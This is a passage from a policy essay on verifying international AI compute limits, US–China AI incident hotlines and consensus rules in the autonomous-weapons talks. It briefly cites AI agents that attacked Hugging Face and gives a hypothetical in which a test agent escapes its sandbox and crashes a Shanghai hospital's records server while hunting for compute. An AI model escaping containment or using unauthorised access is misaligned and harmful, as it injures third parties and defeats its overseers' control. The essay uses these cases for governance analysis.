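The 2026 work addresses parts of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would help because neither government is likely to trust a complicated chip supplied by the other. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the chips were used, and other tools would still have to establish whether that use was allowed. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make rules credible without exposing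 secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious and says that reliable compute meters on chips and cryptographic proof of lawful training do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need.

### Finding the ones that are missing

Random checks cover only registered chips, so they cannot reveal a data centre that a government has left off the register. Iraq hid its nuclear programme from the IAEA in the same way.

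Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites are the weakest point of AI verification. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but its list of large data centres gives the location of only 15%. More work could probably identify many of the other owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. These chips may mostly belong to small, law-abiding companies, but inspectors would have to check.

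Satellites can help outsiders find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or hospital. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with nothing unusual outside. In one test, a program that identified data centres from satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but they would also have to find sites that lack distinctive cooling equipment.

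Electricity records have a similar weakness. One estimate puts the number of data centres using more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than a tenth of a megawatt, roughly what 100 H100s need, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so a suspicious electricity bill doesn't prove that anyone is training AI. The records are useful only if the local power company provides accurate figures, and a cheating government could prevent that.

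These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, though they consider the largest sites hard to hide.

Whistleblowers could reveal secret projects that satellites miss. Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%, but if only 20 know, it falls to 18%. In practice, people's choices aren't independent, and a government that imprisons informants could push both figures close to zero. Small sites are again harder to detect, because they need fewer staff.

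A state that cheats will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch misuse at a known data centre 95% of the time but find a hidden one only 30% of the time, a cheating state faces about a 30% chance of being caught. The state in the earlier example would be deterred only by a chance of at least 60%, so it would build the hidden data centre.

### How ready are the methods?

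The estimates of building time come mainly from Harack and colleagues. They cover the technical work, and governments could take much longer to agree on access.

| Method | What works today | What is missing or untested | Time to build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register | A few firms make the key parts, so inspectors could track new chips | Many existing chips have no known owner | Could start with new chips; no reliable estimate for old ones |
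| Site inspection | Inspectors can count chips and confirm that they are off | Proof of what a running chip does, without exposing secrets | Short for counting, years for the rest |
| Satellites and power records | Good at finding sites above 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Available now, but may never work for the smallest sites |
| Training records | Detailed designs | Tests that expose forged records | Probably a few years |
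| Security features in chips | Some leading chips can already run confidential computations | Resistance to skilled tampering and trust in the manufacturer | Several years for new features to spread |
| Devices outside the chips | The underlying network technology is mature | Purpose-built devices and software to interpret their data | Perhaps several months for devices, a few years for a full system |
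| Whistleblowers and interviews | Governments could start programmes now | Effectiveness in a country that punishes informants | Short |

The simplest tools could therefore soon support a modest agreement, such as one requiring states to declare large data centres and let inspectors count the chips. An agreement on how developers use those chips would have to wait or begin with weak checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends pilot programmes and contests in which experts try to defeat the verification methods. These would serve the same purpose as the practice inspections held before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments could start them without a treaty. Without them, the five-year estimate will remain a guess, because nobody has tested the system as a whole.

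### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a strict limit is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Both countries could keep gathering their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely entirely on an international agency.

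The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. At 40% of their top speed, they would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a single unmonitored group of this size could not easily exceed the 10²⁴ limit.

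At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. If they could not establish what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. An inspector can confirm that a chip is off without learning anything about the model it used to run, so this rule meets both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. The drawback is that the chip can no longer do any useful work.

MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because it considers setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. Other proposals allow much more compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and two further plans in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, running H100 chips at 40%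 of their top speed.

| Limit on one training run | Hidden site with 1,000 chips | Hidden site with 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years |

Sites with 1,000 chips are hard to recognise in satellite images, so inspectors enforcing MIRI's limit would have to find sites that current methods often miss. They could enforce a limit of 10²⁷ much more reliably, but it would permit models trained with a thousand times as much compute. That higher limit could suit a government that expects danger only from the very largest models, but one that shares MIRI's fears would need the lower limit and would have to depend heavily on registering chips before anyone hid them.

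MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft agreement therefore includes export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt forbidden projects. MIRI admits that the plan would sacrifice the American lead and risk leaks of sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist. It also proposes building up to the full agreement in stages, which seems the only realistic way to begin.

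### What if compute matters less?

All these plans depend on dangerous models needing a lot of compute, and better algorithms reduce that need every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The developer could then train it in 100 days with 290 chips instead of 29,000, and the chips would fit into three shipping containers.

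Inspectors would struggle to enforce a limit low enough to catch a secret project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that the more computing power grows during a pause, the sooner such a project could match the most capable AI systems from before the pause, and the less time other countries would have to respond.

MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance. A limit on chips would help by slowing research, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors could also interview many of them. But AI systems are likely to take over much of this research, and inspectors would learn little from questioning a company's 50 best scientists if thousands of copies of a model were doing the work.

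Restrictions on research are also more troubling than restrictions on chips. A government would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue and monitor the people who might pursue them. An authoritarian government could easily use this as an excuse to watch its critics. The case for such restrictions is strong only if the danger is nearly as great as MIRI fears. Without restrictions on research, though, a compute limit gains time but cannot hold indefinitely.

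Dispersed training is a smaller problem than it first seems. Developers can already spread a training run over several data centres, and Harack and colleagues assume that doing so will slow it only slightly. If inspectors monitor every chip, it doesn't matter where the chips are. The danger comes from hidden sites, since 29 of them, each with 1,000 chips and too small for satellites to recognise, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. But if each site had an independent 5% chance of being found, inspectors would have a 77% chance of finding at least one. The MIRI draft has a more awkward gap, because 19 groups of 16 chips could together reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days if they could be linked efficiently over the internet. The run would be illegal, but none of the groups would have an inspector posted to it.

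Developers also use more and more compute after the initial training. Some of it goes into further training, for which the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations, though most other proposals give no such figure. The rest of the compute goes into running the model, which a limit on training does not restrict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already trained, so an agreement that only counted training operations would not have covered the attack.

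States could also agree on rules for running models, and inspectors could use many of the same devices to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a rule requiring tests for dangerous abilities before a developer may deploy a model widely. But inspectors would need to know which model a chip was running and whether that model had passed, and small operations could easily escape notice. A dangerous model could also be deployed within the rules if the tests missed its abilities.

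Verification is least effective against copied model weights. Once a model has been stolen or published, others can copy the file without leaving a trace and run it on ordinary graphics chips. Harack and colleagues note that people can modify an open model for a few thousand dollars. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and so exceed MIRI's limit. An agreement could stop developers from training and publishing stronger models, and could require better protection against theft. Shavit thought enforcing rules on copies already in circulation would mean policing personal computers, which he considered unacceptable.

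## What can hotlines and incident warnings do?

A government can warn a rival about an AI accident to keep the rival from mistaking it for an attack and hitting back. The warning only has to arrive in time and be believed. The government doesn't need to inspect the rival's data centres or find every copy of a model.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that powers that deeply distrust each other could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. This mistake is easy to make because the victim of an intrusion sees the same stolen passwords and broken servers whether a foreign army sent the software or a company lost control of it.

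### The parts of a warning channel

A working channel has five parts, and each prevents a different failure:

1. A trigger defines which events officials must report. Without one, they may argue about whether to call until it is too late to help.
2. A named office on each side has staff on duty at all hours. Otherwise the warning may reach someone who is asleep, has changed jobs or doesn't know whom to tell.
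3. A message format lists what the sender must include, such as the time, the place, the system involved and the steps taken to stop it. This prevents vague messages that the other side could read as threats.
4. A reply time tells the sender when to assume that a message has gone astray and try another route.
5. A follow-up lets both sides correct the first explanation, which is often wrong, and repair the channel if it worked badly.

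The hardest part is deciding which incidents should trigger a warning. Suppose that AI agents from one country cause 200 trivial intrusions and two serious ones in the other country each year. If officials had to report all of them, they would send about four warnings a week, and the people receiving them would soon stop paying attention. If officials had to report only incidents that killed someone, the warning would come after the worst harm. It would help to have technical staff exchange routine reports and to keep a separate procedure for emergencies.

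### Three precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline used teleprinters instead of telephones, which gave translators time to work and left a written record. Each side wrote in its own language and promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour.

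The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, which Soviet forces could not have learned just by observing them.

Leaders could still lie over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. When President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. In 2013 the United States and Russia added a link for cyber incidents, and in 2016 the United States used it to complain about Russian interference in the American election, which Russia denied.

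The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 worked at a much lower level. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely and sometimes pointing their guns at each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required crews to stay clear of the other side's formations, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. The navies handled complaints through their attachés and met once a year to review the incidents.

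The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or set a minimum distance between ships, but American officials reported fewer dangerous encounters. Large American and Soviet fleets shared the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious collision. Naval officers ran the system themselves and kept meeting through most periods of high tension. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there, a dispute that better signals could not settle.

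The third precedent, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, monitors at a Swedish power station detected the radiation and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it. The Soviet government admitted the accident on television that evening. IAEA members adopted the convention on 26 September, and it took effect a month later.

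The Convention requires a country to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any state that the radiation might reach, and to give the nature, time and exact location of the accident. The country must then pass on what it learns about the cause, the weather and the spread of the radiation, and answer questions promptly. Every member names a contact point that is available at all times.

Governments could agree on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster because it barely affected their military strength, since it left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. The Convention sets no penalty for failing to report and no threshold for how much radiation counts as significant. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia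 denied that its plants were responsible. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report anything.

Neighbouring countries can measure radiation and use the wind direction to work out where it came from. An AI agent's attack can be harder to trace because the agent can route it through rented servers in several countries. The victim may then know that something has happened but not whom to ask about it.

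### Calls that China did not answer

In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, American officials could not get their senior Chinese counterparts to answer the phone.

The American and Chinese militaries agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008, but this did not ensure that they would talk in a crisis. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks, and American media reported that calls from Pentagon leaders went unanswered. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. China refused, saying later that the United States had not created the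 right atmosphere.

China may refuse a call to show anger, or because the officer who would answer lacks the authority to say anything before the political leadership has decided on its position. Some Chinese analysts also object to crisis lines on principle. They compare a crisis line to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver, because it could make American forces feel safe enough to operate even closer to China's coast.

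This objection has some force for surveillance flights, which the United States chooses to make, but less for an accident that neither government wanted. Still, China could reasonably complain if American companies kept running dangerous tests and the US government treated a quick phone call as enough to make up for them.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but neither offered a way to check it. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change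 of American government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. In a CNBC interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific aim, a protocol on best practices that would keep AI models away from "non-state actors" (Avcioglu, 2026).

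On 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026)). The negotiators kept chip controls out of it, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump was not looking for much more. Before Xi arrived in Washington that week, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

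Each government then published its own list of what the summit had achieved. Item seven of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) provides for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese list also includes a commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

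The governments had agreed to have a channel but had not agreed how it would work. A week later, Bessent was still preparing to propose a notification process (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). On 10 November he told an audience in New York that he also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

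Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but Xinhua presented this as his own view, not a joint commitment. The article doesn't mention the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

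The claim that Trump and Xi reached a military agreement comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

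Xi may well have agreed to this, since it fits what he said in public and what both countries affirmed in Lima. But Bessent described it in several ways during the same interview, saying at one point that it covered "any" military decision and at another that it covered only the launch of a major operation. Only the first version would apply to a missile defence system that has seconds to react. Without a written text, neither country can hold the other to either version.

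Even the broad version could have little effect in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but has no time to check whether the other side has just sent a warning.

### What is missing

As of early December 2026, the two governments have published almost nothing about how their AI channel works. The table compares it with the three older arrangements.

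| Part | Moscow–Washington hotline | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Nuclear accident convention | US–China AI channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The leaders decide | Dangerous behaviour by ships or aircraft | Radiation that could matter to another country's safety | Not published |
| Office | Operators on duty at all hours | The two navies and their attachés | National contact points and the IAEA | Not published |
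| Message | Written text in the sender's language | Agreed signals, then reports of incidents | Nature, time and place, then further details | Not published |
| Reply time | None fixed | None fixed | "Promptly" | Not published |
| Follow-up | None required | Annual meeting | Updates and consultation | Possibly the AI dialogue |

Experts interviewed by VOA disagree about which incidents would call for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one to be due when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the break-in there would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says both leaders should hear quickly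 about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

Staffing is also unclear. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the September talks, are economic officials, and neither is an obvious person to call during a cyberattack. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body of technical, industry and cybersecurity experts from both countries. It would agree on definitions, share information, run the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. China suspended those meetings in 2022, so a similar body for AI would work only while Beijing was willing to take part.

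The most important gap is in how companies report incidents to governments. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, and Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, but it gives them 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger, and the reports go to a state office. China requires operators of critical networks to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, but that rule covers the victims of an attack better than it covers a developer whose agent is attacking someone else.

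There are no stated consequences for a late or false warning either. This is less worrying, because the older arrangements had no penalties and some of them still worked. Officials might even stay silent if penalties were severe. The AI dialogue could create a milder incentive by listing late warnings in an annual review.

### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes its test environment, uses a leaked password to enter the network of a hospital in Shanghai, and crashes the patient records server while looking for more computing power. Doctors postpone operations and ambulances go to other hospitals, but nobody in the American or Chinese government knows what caused the crash.

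The hospital notices the problem first, whereas the nuclear accident convention assumes that the country where an accident happens will know first and warn the others. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Singapore and suspect the Americans, but have no proof. The company may not know that anything is wrong. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took four days to recognise its own agents, even though the two companies could talk to each other directly.

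Once an engineer finds the escaped agent in the company's logs, somebody has to tell the US government. The company's lawyers may want to wait until they are sure, since an early report could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. If nobody has died, the California law may not apply. Officials then have to decide whether an incident at one hospital is a matter of national security. By now it could be 6 p.m. on Saturday in Washington and 7 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing.

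The message should give the time of the escape, the servers and passwords the agent used, and the steps the company has taken to shut it down. The hospital's technicians can check most of these details against their records. A bare assurance that the incident was an accident would be much less convincing, because an attacker would send the same one. The company may object to revealing how its agent works, and Triolo warns that the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

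At the Chinese end, a duty officer has to answer, understand the technical details and reach someone who can hold back a response. Angry leaders may tell the officer not to pick up. Suppose there are five steps: the company notices in time, it reports, Washington decides to send the warning, Beijing takes the message, and Beijing believes it. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the warning gets through and is believed only 59% of the time.

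Whether the Chinese officials believe a warning depends on how they expect the United States to behave. Suppose they initially think there is a 30% chance that the attack is deliberate. They expect the United States to warn them in time after 90% of accidents, but also to pass off 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents. If a warning arrives, their estimate that the attack is deliberate falls to about 9% (0.06 out of 0.69). If none arrives, it rises to about 77% (0.24 out of 0.31).

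A hotline can make silence dangerous, because officials may treat the lack of an accident report as strong evidence of an attack. If American companies discover and report only 40% of accidents in time, silence should raise the estimated probability of an attack to just 36%. Officials who believed the companies reported 90% in time would think an attack more than twice as likely as it is. Governments could therefore make a crisis worse by announcing a hotline before they have made their companies report incidents.

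One remedy is to let the victim start the exchange. Beijing could send details of the intrusion and ask whether an American system was responsible, and Washington would have to give a first answer within, say, six hours. "We don't know yet" would have to be acceptable, provided U.S. officials were contacting the companies and promised a time for their next answer. Large developers would need someone on call who could search their logs. The two governments could practise with an invented incident. A Chinese scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, has suggested joint or parallel exercises of this kind.

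The procedure works only when a company can recognise the agent as its own. Anyone can run an open-source model, and Bessent said in October that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. If a criminal in a third country sent such a model into the hospital's systems, no developer would have logs to search, and Washington could offer only a denial and technical help.

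## How do voting rules shape what states can decide together?

Two governments can set up a hotline as soon as both agree to it, but a treaty among a hundred or more states needs a rule for deciding when enough of them agree. That rule affects who can block the treaty and how strict it can be.

| Rule | Who can block a text | Whom the result binds | How strict it can be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
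| Consensus, as in most disarmament talks | Any state taking part | States that ratify | No stricter than the most reluctant state accepts |
| Majority or two-thirds vote, as in the General Assembly | Half of the voters, or more than a third | States that ratify, if the text is a treaty | Strict, but unwilling states can stay out |
| Veto, as in the Security Council | Any of the five permanent members, or seven members who withhold their votes | All UN members | Very strict, except against a permanent member or its friends |

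Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects. States don't have to vote yes, so a government with doubts can let a decision pass by staying silent. In 1978 the General Assembly considered consensus essential in two of the three main disarmament bodies, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

Governments with a lot to lose like the consensus rule because nobody can outvote them. Japan's government gave a more general justification in 2024, arguing that rules on autonomous weapons would work only if all the relevant countries, including those with the most advanced technology, agreed to them. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) points out that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not those neighbours.

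Consensus becomes harder to reach as the number of states grows. Suppose 128 governments consider a text and each has an independent 99% chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, while a two-thirds majority is almost certain. Real governments influence each other, and a lone holdout may give way, but a large body that needs consensus will still struggle to pass anything ambitious.

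Consensus also weakens the texts that do pass. Imagine ten states that rate texts from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a total ban). The strictest texts they would accept are 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. By consensus, they can adopt a text rated no higher than 1. With a two-thirds rule, seven states can adopt a text rated 6, and the other three stay out.

Which result is better depends on who owns the weapons. One crude measure is the strength of the text multiplied by the share of weapons it covers. The consensus text has a strength of 1 and covers every weapon, so it scores 1. If the three absent states own 30% of the weapons, the stricter text scores 6 × 0.7 = 4.2, but if they own 90%, it scores only 0.6. By this measure, the stricter text is better unless the absent states own more than five sixths of the weapons. The measure ignores any influence a treaty has on states outside it.

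### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems can select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. Its 128 members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed on a strict ban by consensus before. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. The consensus requirement rests partly on habit. According to a United Nations record, a committee recommended a statement for the 2001 review conference that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decisions by vote. The experts who discuss autonomous weapons, however, are explicitly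 instructed to work and report by consensus, according to a later United Nations document.

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems began with informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group, open to all members, made slow progress. Its 2022 draft report contained many elements of a possible legal framework that most delegations supported, but Acheson (2022) complained in *Road to nowhere* that the version that passed was "hollowed out".

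Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes ten years of argument over the word "lethal" in the weapons' name. China, India, Russia, the United States and others insisted on keeping it. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Switzerland were among those that considered it unnecessary, because the laws of war don't distinguish between weapons by how lethal they are.

In 2023 the members gave the group three years to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments, and divided it into boxes that delegates could discuss one at a time. For the final year he planned to skip the general debate, go straight to the text and ask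 delegations not to introduce new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that the number of supporting countries rose to more than 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. On 4 September the negotiating group adopted its final report by consensus.

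That report sets some fairly concrete duties for armies. They should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the time and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. Responsibility for using them cannot pass to a machine. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. It wanted bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the second ban had broad support but did not appear in the final text.

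In the General Assembly, where no state can block a resolution, governments that want a treaty have won every vote by a wide margin. These are the results in the First Committee, which handles disarmament:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Vote of the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

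The 2026 resolution called on the CCW's members to start negotiating. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, and China abstained. Excluding abstentions, 97% of the votes were in favour. The result had no legal force in Geneva, where Russia, the United States and Israel could each block a decision.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate one within a year. The United States wanted a non-binding document by the end of 2029. It argued that such a document would be easier to update, and governments could apply it without waiting for ratification.

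The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. The delegates couldn't begin the debate, and Thöni halted proceedings before noon. Russia's procedural objections then forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

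When decisions require consensus, a state can block a treaty without arguing against it by objecting to the agenda. In November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) only if observers were limited, so the meeting took place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next year's meeting had a shortened format and ended after 31 minutes (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*).

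Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's representative promised Thöni "full, positive and constructive support".

The real bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed task for the expert group shrank:

- **Early in the week:** A clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
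- **Friday afternoon:** The draft called for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few people seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- **About 2 a.m. on Saturday:** The group would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3:30 a.m.:** The group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia had reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and part of his account comes from talk in the corridors. Thöni confirmed the main point, telling reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

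The final document, which the conference adopted early on 21 November, therefore uses "elaborate" as its operative verb. The experts have to write an instrument, which could be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture, but they don't have to propose any bans. In 2028 they are to recommend, also by consensus, what legal form it should take, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

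The new mandate is still some progress. The members also used the verb "elaborate" in 2022, when they asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations (2023) paper. From 2023 the task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to write the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", as quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). She is right, but the verb matters less than the consensus rule that produced it. Even if the mandate had said "negotiate", Russia could still have rejected the result in 2028.

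The conference never adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure. A dispute about future weapons kept it from formally reviewing how the existing protocols were working, even though civilians in current wars depend on them.

It is hard to tell how many governments opposed a treaty. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied to such claims that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Consensus makes it easy for a government that dislikes a proposal to let another one object, whereas a vote in the General Assembly puts every position on record. The final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

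### Leaving a blocked forum

Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. States have done this at least five times since 1996.

| Treaty | Where the talks were stuck | How states adopted the text | Major powers outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
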